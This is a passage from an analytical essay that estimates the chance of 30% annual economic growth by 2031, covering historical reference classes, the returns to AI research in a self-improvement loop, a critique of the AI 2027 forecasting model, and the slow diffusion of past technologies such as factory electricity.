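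Garfinkel's critics concede much of this. Christiano replied that an error of 50% in the population for AD 1 would erase the apparent acceleration before 1500, and that real errors could easily be larger. He still prefers continuous acceleration, because a model with three separate eras has more adjustable numbers but fits the well-documented period since 1500 badly. Roodman, in a comment on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, argued that Garfinkel had tested too narrow a claim, that the growth rate is exactly proportional to output. That means B is 1, but any B above 0 leads to an explosion. Roodman accepted that growth may come in bursts, and that with such bad data sophisticated mathematics may offer no more insight than a verbal argument.

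Someone who accepts Garfinkel's criticism can still expect another acceleration. If growth has come in separate jumps, as Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* observes, the next question is whether there could be one more. The dispute matters less for a forecast about 2027 to 2031, because even Roodman's equation, taken at face value, doesn't reach 30% growth until around 2041, about six years before it reaches infinity.

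### Has anything like this happened before?

Sceptics are right that 30% growth has never happened, but growth has accelerated greatly before. The running example requires growth to become ten times faster. In Hanson's model, farming shortened the doubling time about 250-fold and industry about 140-fold. Even in Christiano's list, which covers only the last two thousand years, the doubling time falls from 1,000 years to 15. An economist in 1700 who expected growth to continue at the rate of the previous thousand years would have been badly wrong.

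The past accelerations in growth that people cite as precedents were much slower than the one now predicted. Hanson notes that farming populations had been growing for several millennia before farming became the larger part of the economy, around 5000 BC. In Christiano's list, an economic doubling that took 200 years ended in 1765, and the first to take only 20 years began in 1940, so this tenfold acceleration took 175 years. A forecast of 30% annual growth by 2031 implies a similar acceleration in five years.

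It may be fairer to compare a transition's length with the economy's doubling time when it begins. The 175-year transition lasted slightly less than one doubling at the old rate. At 3% growth, output doubles in about 23 years, so a transition of the same relative length would take about 20. In Hanson's much faster illustration, the new era first becomes noticeable in 2041, and within six years output grows by a larger factor than in the previous two million years. But he gets this speed by assuming that the next transition will resemble the few before it. The precedents make a tenfold acceleration within a lifetime believable, but they are weak evidence for one within five years.

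The estimate also depends on whether we count trials in years or in doublings of economic output. When an event has happened s times in n trials, Laplace's rule gives the next trial a chance of (s + 1)/(n + 2). Hanson's data contain two transitions in two million years, which makes the chance of another in any five years about 0.0008%. The same period contains about 26 doublings of output, which makes the chance 3/28 for each doubling. Five years of 3% growth make up about a fifth of a doubling, so the chance over five years is 2.3%. Counting doublings makes more sense if larger economies produce more inventions, but that is a claim about what causes transitions.

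### Using several reference classes at once

No class is good enough to use alone. The following procedure, adapted from Davidson, combines them.

1. List the classes before calculating anything, so that a welcome result can't influence the choice.
2. For each class, calculate the chance of the same event over the same years.
3. Give each class a weight for how closely its cases resemble the present one. The weights add up to 100%.
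4. Lower the weight of any class whose assumptions made the record so far improbable.
5. Take the weighted average, then leave out each class in turn to see how far the result moves.

The fourth step deals with the 50% first-year chance in Laplace's rule. Under that rule, the chance of going 70 years from 1956 without the event was only 1 in 71, or 1.4%. With a first-year chance of 1 in 300, it was 81%. Someone who began with equal weights on the two should now favour the second by about 58 to 1. The record is much less useful for choosing between low values. Lowering the first-year chance from 1 in 300 to 1 in 10,000 only raises the 81% to 99%, but it makes the event about 27 times less likely in the next five years.

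With weights invented for illustration, the procedure gives the running example this starting probability:

| Reference class | Chance in 2027–2031 | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years since farming began | 0.05% | 20% | 0.01% |
| Years of industrial growth, first-year chance 1 in 300 | 1.0% | 30% | 0.30% |
| Years of AI research, first-year chance 1 in 300 | 1.3% | 30% | 0.40% |
| Growth transitions, counted by doublings of output | 2.3% | 20% | 0.46% |
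| Total | | 100% | about 1.2% |

The last class makes the probability too high, because it counts the start of a transition as if growth reached 30% at once. Leaving out any one class gives a total between 0.9% and 1.5%, and using Davidson's lowest and highest first-year chances gives a range of 0.7% to 1.8%. A starting probability of about 1% is therefore reasonable, though someone with very different weights could defend a figure several times higher or lower.

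In a weighted average, the highest estimates have the most influence, so they need the closest checking. Giving a 10% weight to the count that starts with ChatGPT, for example, would add about five percentage points to the total.

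## Testing the mechanism that is supposed to make change fast

Past growth gives the running example a starting probability of about 1%. Anyone who defends a much higher figure needs to identify a cause that earlier centuries lacked. Most people who expect a fast transition point to the research feedback loop, in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company hands a growing share of AI development to its own systems. If that went far enough, an AI system could design and build its successor without human help, which Anthropic calls recursive self-improvement. The company says it has not reached that point and that reaching it is not inevitable.

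Even if AI systems did all the work of improving AI, progress could slow down. Better AI does more research, but the easy improvements come first, so each further improvement takes more work. Progress speeds up only if the AI systems' capacity for research grows faster than the difficulty of finding improvements.

### How the loop works

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, written for the research group Forethought, explain the contest by imagining a fixed stock of computers. At first the computers can run one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. Two papers contain enough ideas to double the software's efficiency, so after two months the same computers can run two AI researchers. Suppose each further doubling takes three times as many papers as the last. Two researchers then need three months to write the next six papers,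 and four researchers need four and a half months to write the 18 after that. Progress slows even though the number of researchers keeps doubling.

Now suppose the second doubling takes only three papers. Two researchers finish them in a month and a half, and if the requirement keeps growing by half, each doubling takes 75% as long as the one before, even though improvements have become harder to find. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) makes the general point that each improvement can take more work while progress accelerates in calendar time. Progress accelerates if the requirement less than doubles each time and slows if it more than doubles.

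Two short formulas describe the whole process. Let A be the performance of the AI software, in units such that doubling A helps research as much as doubling the number of AI researchers. Let C be all the research that anyone has done so far. Then

A = Cʳ

growth of C per month = constant × A

The exponent r is the returns to research, the number of times A doubles for each doubling of C. To double A, researchers have to multiply C by 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the last. But twice as much performance is now available to do the work, which halves the time. Each doubling therefore takes

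2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before. If r is 1, the doublings come at a steady pace. If r is above 1 they speed up, and if it is below 1 they slow down. The imaginary papers that tripled each time correspond to an r of about 0.63, and those that grew by half to about 1.71.

The table assumes that the first doubling takes six months, that AI does all the research and that r stays constant. Ten doublings multiply performance by 1,024.

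| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 35% longer | about 27 years |
| 0.8 | 19% longer | about 12 years |
| 1.0 | the same | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 11% shorter | about 38 months |
| 1.4 | 18% shorter | about 29 months |
| 2.4 | 33% shorter | about 18 months |

Raising r from 0.7 to 1.2 cuts the time from 27 years to just over three. Anyone who uses this loop to argue for or against a fast transition is mostly making a claim about r, whether or not they mention it.

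With any constant r above 1, the doublings also become so short that A reaches infinity at a definite date (after about 55 months if r is 1.2), which no real software can do. Eth and Davidson accept that a fixed set of computers has some maximum performance and that r must fall to zero as AI approaches it. They see no reason to think that this maximum is just above the level of human researchers, but nobody knows where it is.

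The length of the first doubling also matters, because all the times in the table change in proportion to it. Eth and Davidson consider a case in which full automation has already cut the doubling time to one month. Even with an r of 0.7, performance then rises about 30-fold in the first year. They compare this very roughly with the yearly improvement in leading AI systems at the time, including the gains from more and better chips. A loop that eventually fizzles could still produce a year or more of fast progress, starting from systems that can already do a researcher's whole job.

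### Estimates of r

Researchers estimate r by dividing the growth rate of software performance by the growth rate of the research that went into it. For example, Eth and Davidson cite a median efficiency gain of 28% a year on large problems for computer algorithms in general. Programming jobs and computer science degrees in the United States grew by around 7% a year. Dividing the two gives an r of about 4. Eth and Davidson warn that the assumptions behind this figure are questionable, since the number of programmers is a poor measure of how many people work on algorithms.

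Epoch AI, a group that collects data on AI progress, has better estimates. Its researchers compared the efficiency of image recognition software with the number of people publishing on the subject and estimated r at 1.4, with a 90% range from 0.8 to 2.4. In the table, that range corresponds to 18 months to 12 years. Their central estimates for other kinds of software were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a method of planning within fixed limits), 1.6 for how much data a system needs to learn by trial and error, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems.

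Eth and Davidson then adjust the estimates upwards, because techniques applied after the main training run add to the gains in efficiency and because new systems can do things that older ones could not. They think each of these might double r, and their best guess for r is 1 to 4. Adjusting upwards is sensible, but the adjustments rest on judgement, and without them the evidence for an r above 1 is much weaker. Davidson and Tom Houlden modelled the loop in more detail in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, but both Forethought papers draw heavily on the same Epoch estimates, so the second does not independently confirm the first.

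An evaluator who is unsure about r should calculate the result for several values and average the results, because averaging r first can be misleading. Suppose r is equally likely to be 0.7 or 1.2, and the question is whether ten doublings will happen within five years. At the average r of 0.95, the doublings take almost six years, which suggests that the answer is no. But there is a 50% chance that r is 1.2 and the doublings take 38 months, so the probability is 50%.

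Researchers working at the same time duplicate each other's efforts and wait for each other's results, which weakens the effect of r whether it is above or below 1. Suppose that doubling the number of AI researchers raises their output by only 41%. This halves the exponent in the formula, but the dividing line stays at 1 because the historical estimates of r already include such losses among human researchers. Ten doublings then take about 47 months if r is 1.2 and 11 years if it is 0.7. Eth and Davidson expect copies of an AI system to coordinate better than people do. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* argues instead that adding more agents and computing power brings more repetition and loss, and expects progress to be closer to linear than exponential. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) cites a report by Philip Trammell for Epoch AI on how limits to parallel work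 could delay an explosion even after AI does all the research.

### Computing power and experiments

All the estimates of r come from years in which computers were getting faster and more numerous. Researchers used the extra computing power to run more and larger experiments, so some of the progress attributed to people may have come from hardware. If so, r would be lower for AI researchers working with a fixed stock of chips. Experiments use a lot of computing power. By one Epoch estimate, only about 10% of the computing power that OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went into the final training of its products.

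Eth and Davidson reply that better software also reduces the computing power that experiments need. If someone could train a system the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, on a laptop, every researcher with a laptop could run experiments of that size. The reply works as long as small experiments remain informative. If researchers have to test ideas on systems as large as the best ones, the experiments grow along with the systems and no longer need less computing power.

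*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports an estimate that algorithmic progress multiplied efficiency by about 2.5 a year for the largest training runs but by only 1.5 for small ones. If this pattern were extreme, a better algorithm would be useless until a company had enough chips to exploit it, and automated research would stall between chip deliveries. But the pattern may have arisen because researchers knew that more chips were coming and looked for algorithms that suit large systems. With a fixed supply of chips, they might have found different algorithms. An attempt to measure how far labour can replace experimental computing power was inconclusive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI companies could find out by randomly varying how much labour and computing power each team gets.

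Time is another limit, because a new generation of AI can take months to train, however quickly the AI researchers design it. More efficient training could shorten the wait, but developers tend to use the savings to train larger systems. Some improvements are also limited in size. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of low-level code that uses 50% of a chip's capacity, which nobody can improve by more than a factor of two. They expect AI to help most with such problems, where a computer can easily check the answer, and so to produce bursts of growth that may not last.

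### Is the loop strong enough yet?

Tom Cunningham, an economist at METR, and his eight co-authors ask whether AI progress would now keep accelerating if the number of human researchers and the supply of chips stopped growing. They call this self-sustaining acceleration, and in their model it requires the product of three numbers to be greater than 1.

One of the three numbers is the return to research, which plays the same part as r. They assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort both roughly triple every year, which makes the return exactly 1. The second is the effect of efficiency on capability. They find that tripling efficiency adds about seven points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. The third is how much each extra point of capability adds to research effort. They have almost no direct evidence for this, so they calculate the value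 needed for the loop to sustain itself. Seven points would have to triple research effort, an increase of about 15% per point.

To see how close AI is to that threshold, Cunningham and colleagues look at how its effect on engineers' productivity changed between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. In early 2025, studies found no clear gain. In 2026, Anthropic's engineers said in a survey that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, which is below the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and that the effect on research as a whole is smaller still because research also needs computing power. They conclude that the loops do not yet sustain themselves but seem to be getting stronger.

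This is the most careful published attempt to measure the loop, but changing one input could change its conclusion. The paper also cites an estimate that efficiency is growing tenfold a year instead of threefold. With that figure, the return to research is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7% per point, so even 9% would be enough. But if total research effort is growing faster than threefold a year, the return is lower and the threshold higher. It may be, since OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run coding AI had risen 100-fold in six months. The 9% is also an average over more than a year, so the effect of the newest systems could be much larger. That is one reason to repeat the calculation with later data, such as METR's measurement at Anthropic.

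METR's *Economics of recursive self improvement* (2026), by two of the paper's authors, calls the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. It finds none of the proposed limits convincing enough to rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The evidence therefore counts against the claim that an explosion is already under way, but much less against the claim that one could begin within a few years.

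### From software to the whole economy

An acceleration inside AI companies may not spread to the rest of the economy. AI research contains many tasks that a computer can check automatically, such as making a program run faster. AI could become excellent at these while improving slowly at nursing or managing a building site. Cunningham and colleagues consider such a narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than a broad one. It might bring breakthroughs in mathematics and software but have only a modest effect on world output.

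Money can strengthen the loop if better AI raises revenue, which companies can spend on more chips and data to improve AI further. In the model, the strengths of the loops add up. Suppose the research loop has a strength of 0.6 and the economic loops have a combined strength of 0.5. Neither is enough to sustain an acceleration alone, but their total of 1.1 is. The economic loops are slower, however, because companies have to sell products and build data centres. So far their effects are more visible in AI companies' revenues than in the wider economy. The paper cites a survey of over 5,000 executives in which nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment in the past three years.

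Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones gave economists a starting point for this question in 2017, when they worked out conditions under which automation could make growth accelerate or even explode. A standard model of the kind they built on shows why the last part of automation matters most. In the long run,

growth of output per person = growth of technology / (1 − share of work that machines do)

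Suppose technology improves by 1% a year. If machines do a third of the work, output per person grows by 1.5% a year. If they do two-thirds, it grows by 3%, and at 90% it grows by 10%. For 30% growth, machines would have to do almost 97% of the work, weighted by its economic value. An economy could therefore automate most of what people do today without coming close to explosive growth. These growth rates could be too high, because the formula lets cheap machine work make up fairly easily for scarce human work, and bottlenecks would slow growth. They could also be too low, because the formula keeps technology improving at the same slow rate, which the research feedback loop would raise.

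Full automation removes the limit set by human labour but still doesn't guarantee 30% growth. If machines do everything, growth equals the share of output that people invest, multiplied by the yearly output from each dollar of machinery, minus wear and tear. For example, with an investment share of 25%, wear of 5% a year and 35 cents of yearly output from each dollar of machinery, growth would be 0.25 × 0.35 − 0.05, or less than 4%. For growth to reach 30%, each dollar of machinery would have to produce $1.40 a year, four times as much. AI workers that cost very little to build and run might achieve that, but they would have to include robots or find ways to do without physical work.

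Davidson's 2021 report on explosive growth gives a reason to expect such improvements. For most of history, more output fed more people, who had more ideas, which raised output again. This loop broke when richer families stopped having more children. If AI systems could do the work of people, including inventing things, extra output could again provide extra workers. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu later reviewed the arguments on both sides, including objections about regulation, production bottlenecks and the pace of automation. They judged most of the objections unlikely to be decisive on their own. They considered explosive growth plausible if AI can replace human labour broadly, but did not think high confidence was warranted.

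The economist William Nordhaus looked for evidence in economic data. He reasoned that if machines were about to take over the work of producing growth, there should be signs beforehand, such as accelerating productivity and a steadily rising share of income going to the owners of capital. He found most of these signs missing and concluded that no such singularity was near. His data predate the current generation of AI, so they can't show what it will do, but his tests remain useful because they are based on changes in the economy itself, which AI benchmarks don't measure.

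### How to audit a forecasting model

A model can turn a doubtful assumption into a precise date, and the assumption may be hard to find among the code and charts. The timelines model behind *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is good to practice on because an outsider publicly criticized it in detail and its makers replied. It estimates when a company will have a superhuman coder, an AI system that can do any programming the company's best engineers can do, but much faster and more cheaply.

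One version of the model extended METR's measurements of time horizons. A time horizon is the length of task that an AI system can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The model began with a horizon of 15 minutes at 80% success and a doubling time of 4.5 months. In about 40% of the simulations, each further doubling took 10% less time than the one before. An r of about 1.18 in the feedback equation produces the same pattern.

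In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, the blogger titotal (2025) added up the doubling times. The first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, so the total never exceeds 4.5/0.1, or 45 months, and the curve reaches an infinite time horizon in less than four years. This limit does not depend on the starting horizon. Suppose a superhuman coder needs a horizon of about 256 hours, which is ten doublings above 15 minutes. The curve takes 29 months to get there from 15 minutes. Starting from 15 nanoseconds adds another 36 doublings but only about 15 months. A Reddit user tried the 15-nanosecond start on the full model, which also contained slower curves. The median arrival date was 2035, but the most likely date was still the middle of 2026.

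Varying the other inputs shows that the result depends most on how much each doubling time shrinks. If each doubling takes 5% less time than the last, the curve reaches infinity after 90 months. If each takes 15% less, it does so after 30 months. The forecasters fixed this number at 10%, with little evidence and no range of uncertainty. They also assumed that AI would speed up research and added this effect to every curve, including the one they called exponential. It is worth checking whether a model with two sources of acceleration counts the same effect twice.

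Another test is to run the model backwards. When titotal did this, the model implied that AI research in 2022 moved at only about 0.6 times the speed it would have had without AI's help, but one of the forecasters had written that AI tools made such research 3–30% faster. titotal also fitted two curves, each with three adjustable numbers, to METR's 11 data points. Both fitted well, but one predicted an infinite time horizon by 2030 and the other a horizon of a few months. With so few data points, a good fit to the past is weak evidence for one forecast over another.

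Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo replied in December 2025 in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*. They admitted that a programming error caused the strange result for 2022. Halfway to the superhuman coder, their code had AI multiplying the speed of research by 3.06 instead of the intended 1.87. Correcting the mistakes titotal found moved the median date by about nine months. All the corrections and improvements, including those prompted by another critic, Peter Johnson, moved Lifland's median from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%.

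But they defended the accelerating curve and said they should have given it even more weight. An AI system that is better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon by definition, so if such a system is possible, the horizon must at some point grow faster than exponentially. Long projects also depend on general skills, such as planning and noticing mistakes, which carry over from one project to another. On the nanoseconds, they replied that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling time, because the doubling time depends on how capable the AI already is.

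That answers the objection to the starting value but not the one about the 10%. An argument that the curve must bend upwards eventually doesn't show that it is bending now, or how sharply. Lifland tested the assumption by estimating the difficulty of successive doublings without checking what his answers implied for the formula. He found that the curve accelerated too early, since his experience of programming suggested that the effect would become substantial only for tasks lasting weeks or months. He kept the formula because he found no better one that was equally simple. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* traces much of the dispute to how closely a model should match past data, and argues that titotal sometimes demands too close a match. But a model with little data behind it needs good reasons for its shape, and here the reasons supported acceleration in general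 far better than a particular date.

Lifland and Kokotajlo also defend modelling itself, arguing that people who reject a flawed model usually fall back on intuition, which is harder to correct. Their own case supports this, since critics could find the errors only because the forecasters had published the code. Errors can make a forecast too late as well as too early. Davidson built a widely used model of AI takeoff in 2023. *The AI explosion might never happen* reports that model's estimate that AI would take 2.9 years to go from being able to do 20% of mental work to all of it, with an 80% range from 0.8 to 12.5 years. According to Lifland and Kokotajlo, some of the model's key inputs were far off, and correcting them moves its median date for transformative AI from around 2040 to around 2030.

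## How quickly new technology spreads through an economy

Even if the research feedback loop soon produced AI that could do most jobs, world output would not grow by 30% until that AI was doing a large part of the world's work. Diffusion is economists' term for the spread of a working technology through firms, households and public bodies. It takes time because buyers usually have to change other things too, such as their buildings, routines or staff skills. A friction is anything that delays a technically possible change.

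### Electric motors in factories

The best-known example of slow diffusion is electricity, which the economic historian Paul David used to explain why computers had done so little for productivity by 1990. Thomas Edison began selling electric power in 1882, and a factory probably first used it to drive machinery a year later (Devine 1983, *From Shafts to Wires*). Yet in 1899, electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in US factories, and only 3% of homes had electric light (David 1990). Both shares took roughly two more decades to reach 50%. In factories, the share was just over 50% in 1919 and nearly 80% in 1929 (David and Wright 1999, *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*).

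Factories were slow to benefit from electricity because their owners had built them around steam. A single engine turned long shafts under the ceiling of each floor, and leather belts carried the motion down to the machines, which had to stand in rows along the shafts. All the shafts turned all day, even when only a few machines were in use. The first factories to electrify replaced the engine with a large motor and kept the shafts and belts. Devine describes a textile mill in Connecticut where one motor drove 1,200 looms.

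Later, engineers gave each small group of machines its own motor, and eventually each machine. Factories then no longer needed the shafts, so buildings could be lighter and single-storey, and managers could place machines in the order the work passed through them. This new layout was worth more than the saving in energy, but few owners would scrap a serviceable factory to get it. The change sped up only when power from large utilities became much cheaper, from about 1914, and investment boomed in the 1920s.

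Productivity growth was equally late to pick up. For about three decades, US manufacturing output grew less than 1 percentage point a year faster than the labour and capital that went into it. From 1919 to 1929 it grew more than 5 percentage points a year faster, and productivity growth sped up in 13 of the 14 major industry groups.

David and Wright give the end of mass immigration from Europe as much weight as electricity as a cause. After it ended, real hourly wages in industry were 50–70% higher than a decade earlier, and employers had to get more out of each worker. David also warned in *Computer and Dynamo* that the comparison between electricity and computers has many limitations if taken literally. The case is still useful for judging how large an effect to expect, because even in the 1920s, the best decade for electrification, this measure of productivity grew by only about 2% a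 year across the private economy.

The motors also followed the S-shaped curve that is common in diffusion, where use grows slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as the last users convert. The usual formula is

share of users in year t = L / (1 + e^−(a + bt))

where L is the share that use finally reaches, b sets the speed and a sets the date. A curve drawn through 5% in 1899 and 50% in 1919, with L at 100%, gives 81% in 1929, which is close to the real figure. On that curve, going from 10% to 90% takes 30 years.

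### Delays across countries

Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, studied 15 technologies in 166 countries and found that countries adopted them an average of 45 years after their invention. In the 2008 working version, the average was 47 years but the median was only 35, because some very long delays pulled the average up. Fink, Menéndez and Raffo (2026), in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, applied a later version of the method to 31 technologies in 139 countries and found an average delay of 41 years, with much shorter delays for most of the recent inventions.

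| Technology | Year of invention | Average delay in years |
|---|---|---|
| Spinning machines | 1779 | 117 |
| Telephone | 1876 | 51 |
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 |

In Comin and Hobijn's data, a technology invented ten years later than another had, on average, an adoption delay 4.3 years shorter. They point out that this trend cannot continue forever. If the delay kept shrinking at that rate after the personal computer, it would reach zero for a technology invented around 2006.

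These delays do not measure how long a technology takes to transform an economy. Nobody recorded when Argentina adopted steamships, for example, so Comin and Hobijn inferred such dates from how use of each technology grew. In their model, use rises steeply just after a country adopts a technology and then levels off, so use that is still rising steeply suggests late adoption. The method dates the adoption of steam and motor ships to 1813 in the United States and 1959 in Nigeria. For nearly a third of the combinations of country and technology, the estimated adoption date was more than ten years before the technology was invented, often because the data were noisy or began too late. The averages exclude those cases and give a small, poor country the same weight as the United States, which has usually adopted new technology much sooner.

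A technology can also arrive in a country after a short delay and still be used very little. The two-year delay for 4G is based on how many people live within reach of a network, whether or not they use it. Fink and colleagues estimate that, across all the technologies, developing countries use the ones they have adopted only 53% as intensively as advanced economies do.

The 45-year average is therefore a poor forecast for AI. Using it requires a date of invention, and the candidates run from the 1950s to the 2020s. People in most countries could use a chatbot soon after ChatGPT appeared, so AI's delay has been very short by this measure, which does not include how much of their work people do with it.

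### The case for decades

In April 2025 Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, applied this history to AI in their essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so they expect AI to have a large effect. But they expect that effect to take decades, because AI has to go through invention, application and diffusion, and each stage has its own speed limit. In Narayanan's slides of the same title, the large language model is an example of an invention, and a code editor built on it is an example of an application. People first use such an editor to make simple apps, and only later adapt to everything it makes possible.

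Invention is slow when an AI system can learn only from the real world. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* contrasts AlphaZero, a program that became better at chess than any human after three hours of playing itself, with self-driving cars, which have taken about two decades because the software has to learn on real roads. Narayanan and Kapoor think that much valuable work is more like driving than chess. Firms keep some of the necessary knowledge secret and never write down much of the rest, and research on medicines or economic policy requires experiments on people.

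Applications take a long time to develop because a product has to be reliable. OpenAI's 2023 model GPT-4 reportedly scored among the top 10% of US bar exam takers. But the exam mainly tests knowledge of the law, which language models are good at retrieving, and a lawyer also needs skills that are much harder to test.

New technology spreads most slowly where mistakes can do serious harm. The medical software company Epic developed a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. A hospital that has had this experience has good reason to test the next tool for longer, even before the law requires it.

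The essay is partly a recommendation, which makes it awkward to use as a forecast. Narayanan and Kapoor think that people should keep control of AI systems and limit risky experiments, but governments and companies may decide otherwise. Their view is also hard to test in the short run. In a guide on their website, AI as Normal Technology, they call it strange that readers moved towards their view after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed people in 2025. By the same reasoning, an impressive model would be poor evidence against slow diffusion. Figures on what hospitals, law firms and factories do with AI would be a better test.

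### Reasons to expect faster diffusion

Software reaches its users almost immediately. By August 2024, within two years of the first mass-market product, 40% of US adults used generative AI, whereas only 20% used personal computers after three years. Narayanan and Kapoor respond that most of these people used generative AI rarely, and that it accounted for only 0.5–3.5% of work hours. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply to their essay, objects that AI resembles search engines and smartphones more than personal computers, and that a survey of adults leaves out AI built into companies' own systems. Both objections are reasonable, and use has grown since. But quick access to a technology does not by itself reorganize work around it, just as the Connecticut mill kept running its old shafts after it got an electric motor.

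AI might also adapt firms itself. Factory owners had to rebuild around the motor, but *Lab vs. Life* suggests that AI could adapt itself to a job as it exists. If a system could read a company's documents, watch how the staff work and write any missing software, much of the delay in David's account would disappear, because it came from the time people needed to reorganise. This is already partly happening in software, where *AI is Not Normal Technology* reports that Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code wrote about 90% of its own code. Adapting a firm will be harder where the necessary knowledge is only in people's heads or the change involves moving walls and machines.

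New firms can replace slow ones, too. A start-up has no old factory to protect, and some companies ignore rules that hold others back, as Uber did with taxi laws. But new firms take time to grow. One that starts with 0.1% of a market and doubles its sales every year would take nine years to reach half of it. Established firms might react much earlier if they noticed the threat.

These replies make it less certain that diffusion will take decades, but they do not show that a few years would be enough. Even *AI is Not Normal Technology* grants that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong in doubting that the labour market will be unrecognisable in 2035. It disagrees with them mainly about how far AI will eventually go. They also predicted that AI would not clearly beat trained people at forecasting or persuasion, and the paper says this has been proved wrong or soon will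 be. If so, that undermines their case for a ceiling on AI's abilities more than their case for slow diffusion.

Slow diffusion lowers the chance of explosive growth much more than the chance of serious harm, because harm does not require many users. Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, observes that breaking one link is enough to break a chain, so a single criminal with a very capable AI could do enormous damage by hacking the financial system or a virology lab. A government could also deploy an AI weapon while most of the country's offices still worked as before.

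### Bottlenecks and weak links

A bottleneck is a step that does not speed up and so limits the speed of the whole process. If a share p of the time becomes s times faster and the rest stays the same, the whole process becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Speeding up one part of a process can save no more than the time that part took, a limit computer scientists call Amdahl's law. Suppose a programme to develop a medicine takes ten years, and AI makes 30% of that time ten times faster. Those three years shrink to 0.3, so the programme takes 7.3 years. If AI did its part instantly, the programme would still take seven.

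| Share of the time that AI speeds up | Ten times faster | Instant |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 7.3 years | 7 years |
| 60% | 4.6 years | 4 years |
| 90% | 1.9 years | 1 year |
| 99% | 1.1 years | 0.1 years |

Speeding up more of the steps soon matters far more than making the same steps even faster.

Jones applies this idea to the whole economy and calls the slow steps weak links. How much they limit output depends on how easily one kind of work can replace another, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. At an elasticity of zero, inputs are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes, and higher values mean that one input can more easily replace another. At an elasticity of 0.5, output rises by the factor in the formula above, except that p is now the improved work's share of total costs. Software makes up about 2% of US output, so at this elasticity an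 unlimited supply of free software would make the country only about 2% richer. At an elasticity of 1, output rises by a factor of sᵖ, which has no upper limit. Making 30% of all work ten times as productive would then double output, compared with a 37% increase at an elasticity of 0.5.

In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) fit a weak-links model to US historical data and find that machines' productivity at individual tasks has grown at least three percentage points a year faster than people's. The main benefit of automation has been to move tasks from slowly improving people to rapidly improving machines. A Markus' Academy summary of their talk, *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), attributes about half of past growth to automation.

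Their projections depend heavily on how soon machines take over the remaining tasks. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) cites figures from the paper in which output is only 4% higher by 2040 and an explosion in growth might become detectable some time after 2100. In the fastest scenario, growth reaches 13% a year by 2040, according to *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026). Bayesian Investor expects at least 30% by then because he thinks automation will happen earlier than Jones allows for. The paper is a preliminary draft, and its numbers may change.

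The bottleneck argument fails when someone can skip or replace the slow step. Factory owners got rid of their shafts and belts instead of making them ten times better. If AI could predict a medicine's effects well enough for doctors to accept a much shorter trial, part of the seven years would go too. The formula also limits only how much faster each project can get, not how many can run at once. With enough laboratories and patients, ten times as many programmes would produce ten times as many medicines, although the first would still take 7.3 years. Once machines can do every essential step, including the physical ones, people will no longer slow the work down. Past economic data cannot show how soon that will happen, because the economy has always depended on people for some of those steps.

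### How much firms use AI

The US Census Bureau asks firms whether they have used AI in any part of their business during the past two weeks. The share that said yes rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to figures in the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026) and Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026). At that pace, half of US firms would be using AI some time in 2031, though adoption often speeds up midway. Any use counts, so a firm where one person drafts advertisements with a chatbot is counted the same as one that has automated its accounts department.

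*The state of AI in 2026*, by the consultancy McKinsey, reports that 40% of firms with more than $1 billion in yearly revenue were scaling up AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. Agents are systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. But the share of firms reporting any effect on earnings before interest and tax stayed at 37%. Even a very small effect would count, and these are the firms' own estimates.

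Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases of finished software by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads (MIT Sloan, *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, 2026). The bottleneck formula gives a rough idea of how such a gap could arise. If coding took up about 36% of the work behind a release, making it 2.8 times faster and changing nothing else would raise releases by 30%. The rest of the work might be deciding what to build, checking it and fixing it. The 36% is only an illustration, because more code doesn't necessarily mean faster coding. Downloads may not have kept up because people don't want 30% more software, or because some of the new programs are for private use and wouldn't show up in download counts.

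### What this means for 30% growth by 2031

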